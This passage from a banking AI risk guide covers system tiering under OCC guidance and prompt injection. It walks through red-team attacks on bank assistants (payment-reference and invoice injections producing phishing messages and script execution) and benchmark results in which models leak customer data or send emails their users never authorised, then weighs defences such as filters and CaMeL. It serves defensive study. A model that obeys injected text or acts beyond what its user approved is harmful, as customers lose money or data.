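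FINOS suggests a short procedure for choosing the risks that apply to a given use case. A team that has mapped its system can also go through the map row by row and find the FINOS entry for each component. For the supplier's model, the relevant entry is "Foundation Model Versioning", which covers changes the supplier makes. For the document store, it is "Inadequate System Alignment", which covers instructions injected into a firm's own knowledge base and more ordinary faults, such as a long document pushing a regulatory caveat out of the model's context. Another entry, on availability, includes a risk that a security team thinking only about theft could easily miss. This is "denial of wallet", in which very long inputs or an agent's repeated calls run up large bills or exhaust the service.

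The catalogue is less useful for the fraud-scoring model, although its entry on bias discusses credit scoring. A bank also can't use it to determine how likely a risk is in its own systems or how much to spend on addressing it, so the bank needs a way to rank systems.

### The OCC's principle for ranking systems

The OCC's overarching principle is that a bank's controls could be more intensive when the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse are greater. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, by the degree of human oversight and by the "transfer of agency", but technical sophistication is not one of the criteria. Transfer of agency means how much of the deciding and acting the bank has handed to the system.

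The OCC's comparison of a simple transaction agent with a sophisticated drafting model shows why. Suppose the simple agent tops up a customer's current account from savings whenever the balance falls below €100. If another program reports balances in cents and the agent reads them as euros, it treats a balance of €50 as €5,000 and doesn't top up the account. If it instead reads euros as cents, it makes unnecessary transfers for every customer it serves until someone stops it. A drafting model may make many more mistakes, but an employee reads each draft before it is used.

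Sophistication still matters somewhat, because the factors Morrison Foerster list for classifying a system include explainability and provenance (where the model and its data came from), and a large rented language model tends to do badly on both. The other factors are the consequence of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers and finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, the scope of permissions, and dependence on other systems. A complex model may well be more likely to fail in ways its developers did not expect. But consequences are the better place to start, because banks can work out fairly well what harm a misused payment tool could do, while they have little basis for estimating how often an attacker will try a prompt injection and succeed.

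Some bankers had reached a similar position before the OCC published its guidance. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, treats an agent's capabilities as only part of the decision, along with the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. The OCC's version will probably carry more weight. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even when it isn't binding.

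### Three systems on an illustrative scale

The OCC's framework includes a tiering method and tier definitions, but they are illustrative, and a bank can build its own scale from the same criteria. The scale here is likewise only an illustration and is not the OCC's. It gives each system one to three points on each criterion:

- **Consequences.** One point if staff can correct a failure inside the bank, two if it could cost individual customers a limited sum, and three if it could affect many customers at once or cause a very large loss.
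- **Agency transferred.** One point if the system only drafts or advises, two if it prepares an action for someone to approve, and three if its output takes effect automatically.
- **Human oversight.** One point if a qualified person checks everything before use, two if the check is partial or the person sees only part of the picture, and three if nobody looks until afterwards.

A total of three or four points puts a system in Tier 1, five to seven in Tier 2, and eight or nine in Tier 3.

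| System | Consequences | Agency | Oversight | Total | Illustrative tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal drafting tool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fraud-scoring model | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Payments assistant, customer approves each payment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Payments assistant, may pay bills under €50 without approval | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

The drafting tool is in the lowest tier, although it may use the most advanced model of the three systems. The fraud model is the oldest technology but is in the highest tier, because it scores every outgoing payment and the bank's software automatically holds suspicious ones. It gets two points for oversight because analysts review only the payments that are held.

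The payments assistant starts in Tier 2, with two points for oversight because the customer's tap is only a partial check. A stricter reviewer might give it three points for consequences, since a faulty update would reach every customer at once. That would bring the total to seven and leave the tier unchanged.

Suppose the bank lets the assistant pay bills under €50 without the customer's tap. The model, supplier and data sources stay the same, but the assistant now acts without approval, and nobody sees those payments until afterwards. This one permission adds two points and moves the assistant to Tier 3. The new limit is only a tenth of the old one, but the assistant can still make larger payments with approval, and ten payments of €49 overnight would cost the customer €490.

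A daily cap would reduce that loss, so the team might ask for a lower tier. The bank should refuse, because the team could later argue that a Tier 2 system doesn't need such a strict control, remove the cap and keep the lower tier. It is safer to set the tier as if the cap did not exist, then count the cap towards what Tier 3 requires.

Human oversight is harder to treat this way because the OCC makes it one of the criteria. A team could lower its system's score by naming a reviewer who approves 2,000 actions a day without reading them. The points for oversight should therefore depend on what the reviewer can see and has time to stop. Morrison Foerster lists the volume of operations among the factors that may determine how closely people need to be involved.

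The tier then determines what approval, controls and testing a system needs. For systems with more serious consequences, the OCC suggests tighter restrictions on autonomy, stronger controls, more direct oversight, more independent validation and better preparation for failure. On the illustrative scale, the owner alone might approve a Tier 1 system. A Tier 2 system might need tests for all four failures before release, and a Tier 3 system might also need testers from outside the team and a shutdown procedure that staff have rehearsed.

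Two systems in the same tier can need quite different controls. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns about "under-classification", where a category is so broad that it hides differences in risk. In its example, the market and regulators for a time before the 2008 financial crisis treated all debt with the top AAA rating as equally safe, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or a slice of repackaged risky mortgages. The fraud model and the assistant with automatic payments both score eight, but only the assistant can read an injected instruction. The tier indicates how much control a system needs, and the bank has to use the map to choose the specific controls.

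### How mapping goes wrong

An inventory compiled from design documents can be wrong on the day it is finished. For example, a developer may have given the assistant a broad database tool during testing and never removed it. The inventory lists "look up transactions", but the tool's credentials also allow it to change records. Even a currency converter that takes its rates from a public website adds a tool and a new data source, and it lets whoever runs the website write to the assistant's context. Staff can compile a more reliable list from the running system, using the tool descriptions that the software actually sends to the model and the permissions on the accounts those tools use.

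Suppliers can also make an accurate record out of date. A routine update may add an AI summary to software the bank bought before language models were common, and nobody opens a new entry because there is no new contract. Where the bank knowingly uses a supplier's language model, FINOS warn that the provider may still change the model or its configuration without telling customers. Many models also run with hidden instructions that the provider can rewrite while the customer's inputs stay the same. Contracts can require suppliers to announce new AI features, and the bank can keep such features off until the owner has mapped them.

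Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may reassess a use case when a material change occurs. People can disagree about what counts as "material", and a team under pressure to launch will tend to call its change minor. A bank can avoid most of these disagreements by listing the triggers in advance: a new tool, a new data source, a higher limit, a removed approval step, or a different model or supplier. Anyone who makes one of these changes then has to update the map and score the system again, even if the change was quick to code.

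For prompt injection, the most important mistake is trusting a field because it sits in the bank's own database. The bank's software records when a payment arrived and how much it was for, so those values are good evidence, but the payment reference is whatever the sender typed. People outside the bank also supply the names of business accounts, the text of complaints, and the caller statements repeated in call-centre notes. A map should therefore not mark the whole transaction database as "internal, trusted", even though that label is correct for most columns, because an attacker can fill in the others by sending a one-cent transfer.

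## How prompt injection works and what it has done in banking

Most payment references don't change how a bank's assistant behaves, because the model treats text such as "rent for May" as the description of a payment. But the model may treat a reference with different wording as a request, and programmers cannot rule this out.

### Why a model has no dependable boundary

In SQL injection, an attacker types SQL commands into a web form. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Developers prevent the attack with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the typed entry. The website first sends the command with a gap for the entry, and the database works out what the command does. The database then treats the entry only as a value to look up, so nothing in it can change the command, even if the attack is new.

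A language model has no such separate step. The markers that developers place between the bank's rules and an invoice are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the model gives them weight only because its training rewarded it for doing so. This learned behaviour tends to hold for text that resembles the training examples but can fail for text that doesn't, and attackers can exploit this because they choose the text they inject.

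Separating instructions from data is also hard because the data is supposed to influence what an assistant does. A customer who asks it to "pay this by the due date" wants the model to take the date and amount from the invoice, but not to make a second payment because the invoice says to. In a parameterised query, the data never decides which operation the database runs. With an assistant, whether the data's influence is proper depends on what the text means, so software can't determine this just by tracking where the text came from.

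David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. Many people experienced in web security, David C has found, assume the two flaws are alike, which can lead them to expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection. There is a good chance that none will ever exist. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so a bank can only make an attack less likely and limit the harm. Prompt injection could follow the pattern of SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after countless websites had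 come to depend on databases without protecting them.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the person talking to the assistant. A customer might tell the payments assistant that the €500 limit no longer applies and ask it to prepare a payment of €5,000. Such an attacker has already logged in and can usually make the same payment by hand, so the gain is limited to whatever the assistant can do that the customer can't. The attack may still be serious if, for example, the assistant's tools can reach other customers' records.

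In indirect injection, the attacker puts text in data that the model will process, and somebody else triggers the attack by asking an ordinary question. The attacker needs no login and may never see the conversation. Indirect injection is the greater danger for a bank because the victim is a customer or employee who has done nothing unusual.

The payments assistant already reads payment references and invoices written by outsiders. A payment reference arrives without any action by the customer, while an invoice can hold far more text but reaches the model only if the customer uploads it. Outsiders can also get text to a bank's models through emails and support messages. An employee may ask an assistant to summarise a client's email or draft a reply, and that assistant may have access to many clients' records. Anyone who can open a chat or file a complaint can write to the system that sorts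 and answers support messages.

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) add merchant details and staff notes about customers. Nobody designed these fields to carry instructions, and they became a security problem only when the bank connected a language model to them.

### The bunq test

Vissers and Van hamme of the security company Blue41 published the best-documented case at a named bank on 29 April 2026, after testing the AI assistant of bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. They do not name the assistant they tested. bunq (2025) reports that its assistant Finn works in 38 languages and has answered millions of queries.

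The testers transferred €0.02 to the target's account, wrote instructions to the model in the description field, and did nothing more. When the target later asked a routine question about recent transactions in the banking app, the bank's software fetched the records, including the two-cent transfer, and placed them in the model's context. The model followed the instructions and showed the target a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

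The usual phishing advice, to distrust links in emails and open the bank's app instead, would not have helped this customer, because the message was in the app. The message could also include the customer's real transactions, which a stranger's email normally can't. An attacker could steal from the customer even if the assistant had no payment tool, because the customer might act on the false message.

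bunq already had filters in place. A crude injection triggered them with high confidence, but a more careful one looked like ordinary transaction data when examined on its own, and the filters missed it. The text became dangerous only in combination with the customer's question, the software that retrieved the record and the model's freedom to write a reply.

The testers discussed several remedies with bunq, such as showing the model fewer fields written by outsiders and restricting links in its replies. The testers and bunq then confirmed that the bank's measures had resolved the vulnerability. The testers do not state which measures the bank introduced or how often the attack had worked.

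Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, and a version of the post without the bank's name ends with an offer to assess the reader's own systems. The advice to buy monitoring therefore warrants some caution. The demonstration is more credible because it concerns a named bank and is consistent with other researchers' findings. It was a controlled test, and the testers report no attack on a real customer.

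### A second bank and the question of losses

In August 2026 the security firm Positive Security described an attack on the chatbot of its own business bank, which it did not name (*Banking AI XSS*, 2026). The attack combined prompt injection with cross-site scripting, a much older kind of flaw. The bank's website displayed parts of the chatbot's reply as web code instead of plain text. If the model repeated text that an attacker had supplied, the customer's browser could run it as a program inside the logged-in banking session. The firm's program only fetched the user's email address, but the firm found that multifactor authentication was the only remaining barrier to more serious harm, such as emptying the account.

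They tried delivering the text in a PDF invoice, where it was invisible to the reader, and in a pair of one-cent transfers. The reference in a euro transfer can hold only 140 characters and excludes the symbols that web code needs. These limits would normally make it useless for such an attack, but the model restored the missing symbols itself. A bank therefore can't assume that a field is safe because it is short and allows only certain characters.

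The evidence for the transfers is weaker than for the invoice. The researchers were working on live banking systems and did not want to send many strange payments, so in their demonstration they repeated some of the injected instructions in the customer's question, which a real victim would not have done.

Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July, and the bank fixed it on 15 July. The bank had first classified it as a flaw that users could exploit only against themselves, which would have been correct if direct injection had been the only route. After the fix, the website appeared to always display the chatbot's replies as plain text. This stops the attacker's program from running but does not stop the model from following instructions in an invoice.

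As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly traced a customer loss at a bank to prompt injection. Both known attacks on live bank assistants were tests by researchers. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that pay and trade, describes how an injected instruction could lead to an unauthorised transaction. But it focuses on blockchains and newer payment protocols for agents, largely excludes traditional payment systems, and labels some of its attack paths speculative.

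The lack of known losses is only weak evidence that banks are safe. Few banks let an assistant start payments, so attackers have had little to gain so far. A loss could also be hard to recognise. A customer who entered a password after seeing a false message would report phishing. The bank would find the cause only if it had kept the model's context and somebody read it, and even then it might not publish what it found.

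### What the experiments measured

Researchers can learn more about how often injection works by attacking simulated banks. The most widely used simulation is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its banking part gives an agent 11 tools and pairs each of 16 customer tasks with each of 9 attacker goals, for 144 combinations. One customer task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker goal is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The researchers place the injected text in data that the agent will read during the task, run the agent, and then check the simulated accounts with ordinary code. They did not use a second language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool it too.

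The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Across all of AgentDojo's settings, which also include email, travel and workplace chat, the standard attack succeeded in just under half of cases against GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they followed the injection. The attack's wording also mattered a great deal, and the success rate was higher when the researchers counted the best of four wordings for each case.

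In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (May 2026), Sakib, Haque and colleagues repeated the test on 13 models. They placed the same text either in a tool's output, which is how an invoice or a payment reference reaches a model, or in the tool's description, which explains to the model what the tool does. The table shows their banking results for seven of the models as attack success rates (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal).

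| Model | Injection in tool output | Injection in tool description | Attempts at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.8% | 8.9% | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 55.6% | 35.6% | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 10.4% | 144 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 28.5% | 41.0% | 144 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.6% | 77.8% | 144 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 18.1% | 144 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, among the newer models in the test, resisted injected text in tool output far better than GPT-4o did. This is progress against the kind of attack that threatens the payments assistant. Both did worse when the same text was in a tool description. Outsiders can't normally change the descriptions of tools the bank builds itself, but the supplier of an outside tool can write malicious text into that tool's description. In banking, more than half of all pairs of models switched order in the ranking when the researchers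 moved the text, so a bank might choose a different model depending on which score it used.

GPT-5.4 could still be vulnerable despite its 0% result. If the true attack success rate were 2%, 144 independent attempts would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. More importantly, the researchers used mainly one family of attack text, whereas a real attacker can keep changing the wording. OpenAI and Google have also released newer generations of models since then, and these results do not show how those would perform.

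*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) measured leaks of personal data instead of misdirected payments. The researchers used AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and a fictitious banking agent. While the agent worked on a task, an injected instruction asked it to email the customer's details to the attacker. Four versions of the request differed in whether they asked for a password, other personal data or both. The researchers tested six models, all at least a year and a half old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 4.

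Most of the models leaked something in about 20% of cases, and Llama 4 did so in 40%. Every model except Llama 4 refused every time the attacker asked only for a password, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of cases when the attacker asked for other details, such as the balance and address. Safety training, which teaches models to recognise a password as a secret, probably caused the refusals. A balance or home address is less obviously secret, but a fraudster who knows both can make a far more convincing phone call.

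The models also did not always refuse. When the request combined a password with two other details, most of the models leaked the password in at least some cases. A bank can avoid this risk by never giving the model a password.

Alizadeh and colleagues then added 32 tasks, for a total of 48, and tested GPT-4o on them. The average attack success rate was about 15%. It was higher for tasks that involved looking up account information or checking a customer's identity, and lower for transfers and payments. This may be because a request to send personal data stands out less when the agent is already handling such data. The attacker in this study knew more about the system than an outsider normally would, which may have raised the rates.

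*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) covered a wider range of financial work, with 31 simulated settings that included lending, insurance and payments. The weaknesses in these settings were based on real regulatory violations. An attack counted as successful only if it triggered one of these weaknesses in the simulated system, not if it only produced a worrying reply. The average success rate ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% for Qwen3-Max, both of which date from autumn 2025.

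These averages cover all 856 attacks, of which only 214 were prompt injections. The rest included role play, emotional pressure and impersonation of someone in authority. On the two injection techniques, Qwen3-Max failed in 38% and 65% of cases. The chance of success also rises when an attacker can try more than once. Yang and colleagues attacked each weakness in eight ways. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.7% of individual attempts succeeded, but at least one of the eight worked for 26% of the weaknesses.

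*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), the newest finance test, dates from October and measures what happens when an attacker gives share-trading agents false information, without any hidden commands. Five of the strongest attacks, compared on five stocks, succeeded in 45% of cases with GPT-5, 44% with GPT-4o and 65% with GPT-4o-mini. A typical attack would succeed less often. GPT-5 did no better overall than GPT-4o, although it was about a year newer and can reason at length before it answers. It resisted invented facts more often but was more vulnerable to false trading signals.

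A trading agent is supposed to act on news, so an attacker can manipulate it with false news and doesn't need to give it an instruction. This is a different problem from the hidden line in the plumber's invoice. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could buy shares because of an invented announcement.

### Whether agents will always be open to injection

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that whether an agent should act on a message depends on the circumstances: who sent it, who will receive the result, whose data is involved, what kind of data or action it is, and who authorised it. They take this list from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. They reject the usual view of injection as an instruction hidden in data. In their account, an attacker succeeds by misrepresenting one of these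 circumstances, for example by inventing an approval.

The argument has three main premises. A useful agent must sometimes act on other people's claims, since an agent that ignored them all would also ignore a genuine approval. The agent can't check some of those claims before it has to decide. And an attacker can write the same words as an honest sender.

Suppose a builder's email gives new account details and mentions that the customer has already agreed to them. The assistant has no way to check this. Let *p* be the probability that it pays the new account. The assistant sees exactly the same information whether the email is genuine or forged, so *p* is the same in both cases. If the email is forged, the assistant pays the attacker with probability *p*. If it is genuine, the assistant wrongly refuses to pay the builder with probability 1 − *p*. The two chances of error always add up to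 one:

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

An assistant that pays one time in ten pays a tenth of the forged requests and refuses nine tenths of the genuine ones. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. A more intelligent model can't improve on this, because nothing in its input distinguishes a forged email from a genuine one.

The proof is correct but narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that an agent can't avoid both errors if it faces two situations that look identical but call for different actions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not show that every bank assistant will face such a pair. They extend the result to every set of checks an agent might have, but only by assuming that each set leaves at least one such pair. They also predict that these cases will become more common as agents gain independence, which is reasonable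 but not part of the proof.

The theorem isn't specific to language models. A bank clerk who received the builder's email and could not phone anyone would face the same choice. In that sense the theorem is about fraud in general, which banks have long managed without eliminating. The hidden line in the plumber's invoice is different, because a model could ignore it and still pay the bill, without refusing anything legitimate. Such attacks persist because current models lack a dependable boundary between instructions and data. The theorem does not rule out a future design that has one.

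The paper's experiments are more worrying than its theorem. The researchers tried to make an email assistant send an email when its user had asked only for summaries or similar help. Ordinary emails with a false claim of authorisation worked less than 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then had a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new attack emails and revise them after each failure, with up to 15 attempts in each of three separate runs. This succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by forging an earlier message from the user. The same emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

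The same model, GPT-5.4, had a 0% attack success rate against injected text in tool output in the AgentDojo banking test. The tasks were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a perfect score against a familiar attack proves little about how a model will handle an attacker who adapts. The email test also made the attack easier in one respect, because the researchers had told the assistant to send emails without asking the user whenever it judged this appropriate. The payments assistant has to wait for the customer to tap to approve a payment, although a customer who sees a familiar name may approve it anyway.

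Other results in the paper suggest that clear limits help. In 100 scenarios with no attacker, an email from a colleague combined a permitted request with one the user had not authorised. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of cases and the older GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated plainly that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

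The theorem stops applying once the agent can obtain evidence that separates the genuine case from the forged one, so checks can still help. Banks are better placed to make these checks than the makers of a general email assistant. A bank knows which accounts a customer has paid before, can often compare a payee's name with the name on the account, and can ask the customer a question through a channel that the attacker doesn't control. If the customer has paid the plumber for years, the bank can detect a false account number by comparing it with the old one. A first payment to a new builder is harder to check. The bank has no history to compare, the name on the account may match because the fraudster chose it, and the customer may know only the account details on the invoice.

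## Controls against prompt injection and what they cost

Some controls against prompt injection work only if a model detects the hostile text. Others limit what the text can do even when the model follows it completely. The second kind gives a much stronger guarantee, but it usually also stops the assistant from doing some legitimate work.

Researchers therefore measure both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes. Syed and colleagues warn against directly comparing results for defences that act at different points in a system. Comparisons are safest between defences tested in the same study.

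### Added instructions

The easiest control to implement is adding text to the model's context. A developer can put markers around each invoice and tell the model never to follow instructions between them, a technique known as spotlighting. The developer can also repeat the customer's request after the invoice, so that the model reads it last.

These additions hardly reduce a model's ability to complete tasks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o was attacked while it worked on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the widely used simulation. It completed 78% of them with no defence, 82% with spotlighting and 81% with the repeated request.

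These two techniques also stop AgentDojo's own attacks, whose wording is fixed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured attack success rates as low as 1% against them, but the rate rose above 95% when a program could keep revising the attack text. Much the same kinds of attack worked with the added instructions as without them. A bank has little reason to leave such instructions out, but they won't stop a persistent attacker.

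### Filters and the base-rate problem

A filter reads incoming text before the assistant's model does and removes whatever looks like an injection. Many filters are small classifiers trained on known attacks, while others are full language models. A filter can look perfect in a fixed test. In *PromptArmor* (2025), one built on GPT-4.1 cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 55% to zero.

Defences do worse when the attacker can change the wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a program that had six rounds to improve each attack, using only the success rate of its attempts as feedback. PIGuard, a classifier, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. In one bill-payment case, the successful text looked like an ordinary part of the bill.

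Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found the same weakness using pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In each pair, only one email falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to act. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, told the emails apart about as well as random guessing would.

Filters also delete text the assistant needs. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard and a similar classifier, ProtectAI, cut the completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a detector reduced the share of banking tasks completed under attack from 78% to 34%.

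When attacks are rare, even an excellent filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal text. If a bank runs it on a million payment references, 10 of them hostile, it will flag about 10,000 harmless references and about 10 hostile ones.

Hostile references flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

Normal references flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.001

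The filter raises about 10,000 alarms, and about 1 in 1,000 is real. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need about 167 hours to find ten hostile references, and would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one normal reference in 100,000.

The filters that Yang and colleagues tested on FinVault, their set of simulated finance tasks, were far less accurate. Llama Guard 4 caught the most attacks, 61%, but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. Its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, flagged 44% of legitimate requests and only 37% of attacks. At Llama Guard 4's rates, the million payment references would produce about 300,000 alarms, of which six would be real attacks. Payment references are much simpler than FinVault's requests, so the true figures would differ, and a bank should measure them on its own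 data before it buys a filter.

The bank's response to an alarm matters as much as the filter's accuracy. If software hides a flagged reference from the model but still shows it on the customer's statement, 10,000 false alarms only stop the assistant from discussing 1% of references, which is a minor nuisance. The same filter is unusable if every alarm blocks a payment or goes to an analyst.

### Models trained to rank instructions

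Developers can extend the training that makes a model favour the bank's instructions, so that it also ranks the customer's request above text from a tool. Meta SecAlign is a Llama model with extra training to resist injection. Only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it, but Nasr and colleagues raised the rate to 96% with adapted attacks.

Such training can have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant requests that allowed it only to read and summarise, then showed it emails containing the false claim that the assistant was authorised to reply. The ordinary Llama model sent a reply in 54% of cases and the SecAlign version in 88%. In another test, they asked both models to report suspicious emails. The ordinary model flagged 90% of the injections, and SecAlign only 55%. A bank that wants its assistant to warn staff about attacks should test that ability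 separately.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, including added instructions, special training and filters. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Adding more filters did not solve the problem. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants, whose attacks together succeeded in every scenario. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

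The attackers in these tests had large computing budgets and sometimes saw a filter's confidence score. Weaker attackers also do well against weaker models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, across several defences on a small Qwen model, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for attacks that adapted to each defence.

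Newer models resist more prompt injection attacks, but not all of them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget. The attacking program also ran on Gemini 4 Argon, so attacks are likely to improve as models do.

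A stranger who attacks a customer's assistant through one-cent transfers rarely sees its replies, which makes the attack hard to improve. But anyone who opens an account at the bank can practise on their own assistant. The bank should therefore look for accounts that repeatedly trigger its filters, even when every attempt fails.

### Less data in the context

A model can't follow an instruction it never receives, so software can withhold payment references from the payments assistant whenever a question doesn't require them. For example, answering "how much did I spend on groceries in May?" requires amounts, dates and merchant categories, but not payment references.

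The same approach protects private data. AirGapAgent, one of the systems in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), limits the private data available in a conversation, so a successful attack exposes less of it.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this control. They hid all untrusted text from GPT-4o and let it refer to each hidden item only by a name. Successful injections across AgentDojo fell from 152 to zero. The share of banking tasks completed also fell, from 98.8% to 57.4%, because many tasks require the agent to know what a document contains.

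### Restricted outputs and links

The bank can also check the model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against a program that tried, over hundreds of rounds, to extract secrets from a model's context. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each revealed all the secrets. The only defence that prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks, was ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery.

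That result may not extend to every harmful reply, because code can search for a password the bank knows is in the context, but nobody can list every sentence a fraudster might want a customer to read.

Links are easier to control. The bank can remove them all or allow only addresses on its own list. Either makes it harder for a false message like the one in the bunq test to lead the customer to a fake login page. The same code can remove phone numbers that don't belong to the bank. It should also block images from outside addresses, because an image's address can carry customer data to whoever runs the server it points to. The drawback is small, since customers lose only the occasional useful link to a shop or supplier.

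### Six designs that limit what untrusted text can do

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model may remain vulnerable. It argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees, all of which make the agent somewhat less flexible.

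In the *action-selector* design, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions. Software carries out the chosen action and shows the result to the customer, but never returns it to the model. If the customer asks "what did I pay the plumber?", the model selects "show payments to one payee" and the app displays the list. An instruction injected into a payment reference appears on the screen as harmless text. The assistant can't summarise or explain the results, so it does little more than match customers' requests to actions on the list.

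With *plan-then-execute*, the model lists all its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and software blocks any others. For "pay this invoice", the plan would be to read the invoice and prepare one payment. A line hidden in the invoice can't trigger a second payment or a search of the customer's transaction history. But the model fills in the account number after it reads the invoice, so an attacker can still redirect the planned payment, and this design alone would not have protected the plumber's customer.

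*Map-reduce* is for tasks with many documents. A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and returns an answer in a narrow format, such as yes, no or a number. Software or another model then combines the answers. If the customer asks which of 40 invoices are overdue, a doctored invoice can produce a false answer about itself but can't affect the answers about the other 39.

The *dual LLM* design splits the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model finds an account number in an invoice, software stores it under a name such as ACCOUNT_1. The privileged model calls the payment tool with that name, and the software substitutes the number. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't reach the privileged model, but it can still cause the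 quarantined model to extract the wrong number.

*Code-then-execute* goes further by having the privileged model write a short program for the whole task. The program can call tools and send untrusted text to quarantined models. Because it sets out every step, other software can trace each value from its source to the tool that uses it. The design doesn't guarantee that the values are correct, so a payment program still needs a check on the account number.

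*Context minimisation* deals with hostile text in the customer's own message, such as a paragraph copied from a scam website. The model turns the message into a database query, and software then deletes the message from the context. The model writes its reply from the query's results alone, so the pasted text can affect the reply only by distorting the query. The method offers no protection if the results contain an injection, as a list of payment references might.

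### CaMeL: tracing where each value came from

CaMeL is a code-then-execute system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It adds a check on where each value came from. In the plumber's case it would work as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only the customer's request. It writes a program to read the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and prepare a payment.
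2. The quarantined model reads the invoice, follows the hidden line and returns the attacker's account number.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records that this number came from the invoice.
4. The program calls the payment tool. The bank's policy allows account numbers only from the customer or from the bank's record of past payees, so the interpreter refuses the call.

If the policy in the last step accepted account numbers from invoices, CaMeL would prepare the payment to the attacker.

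To set up CaMeL, developers must document the format of each tool's output, because the privileged model has to write code that handles the output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time task. Developers must also write a policy for every sensitive tool, which is probably harder.

The larger drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.2% to 28.1%. They did not run CaMeL on a second, more open-ended set of tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each setting. Other researchers who had run it on those tasks found that no attack succeeded and the agent completed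 no tasks.

### FIDES: labelling data as trusted or untrusted

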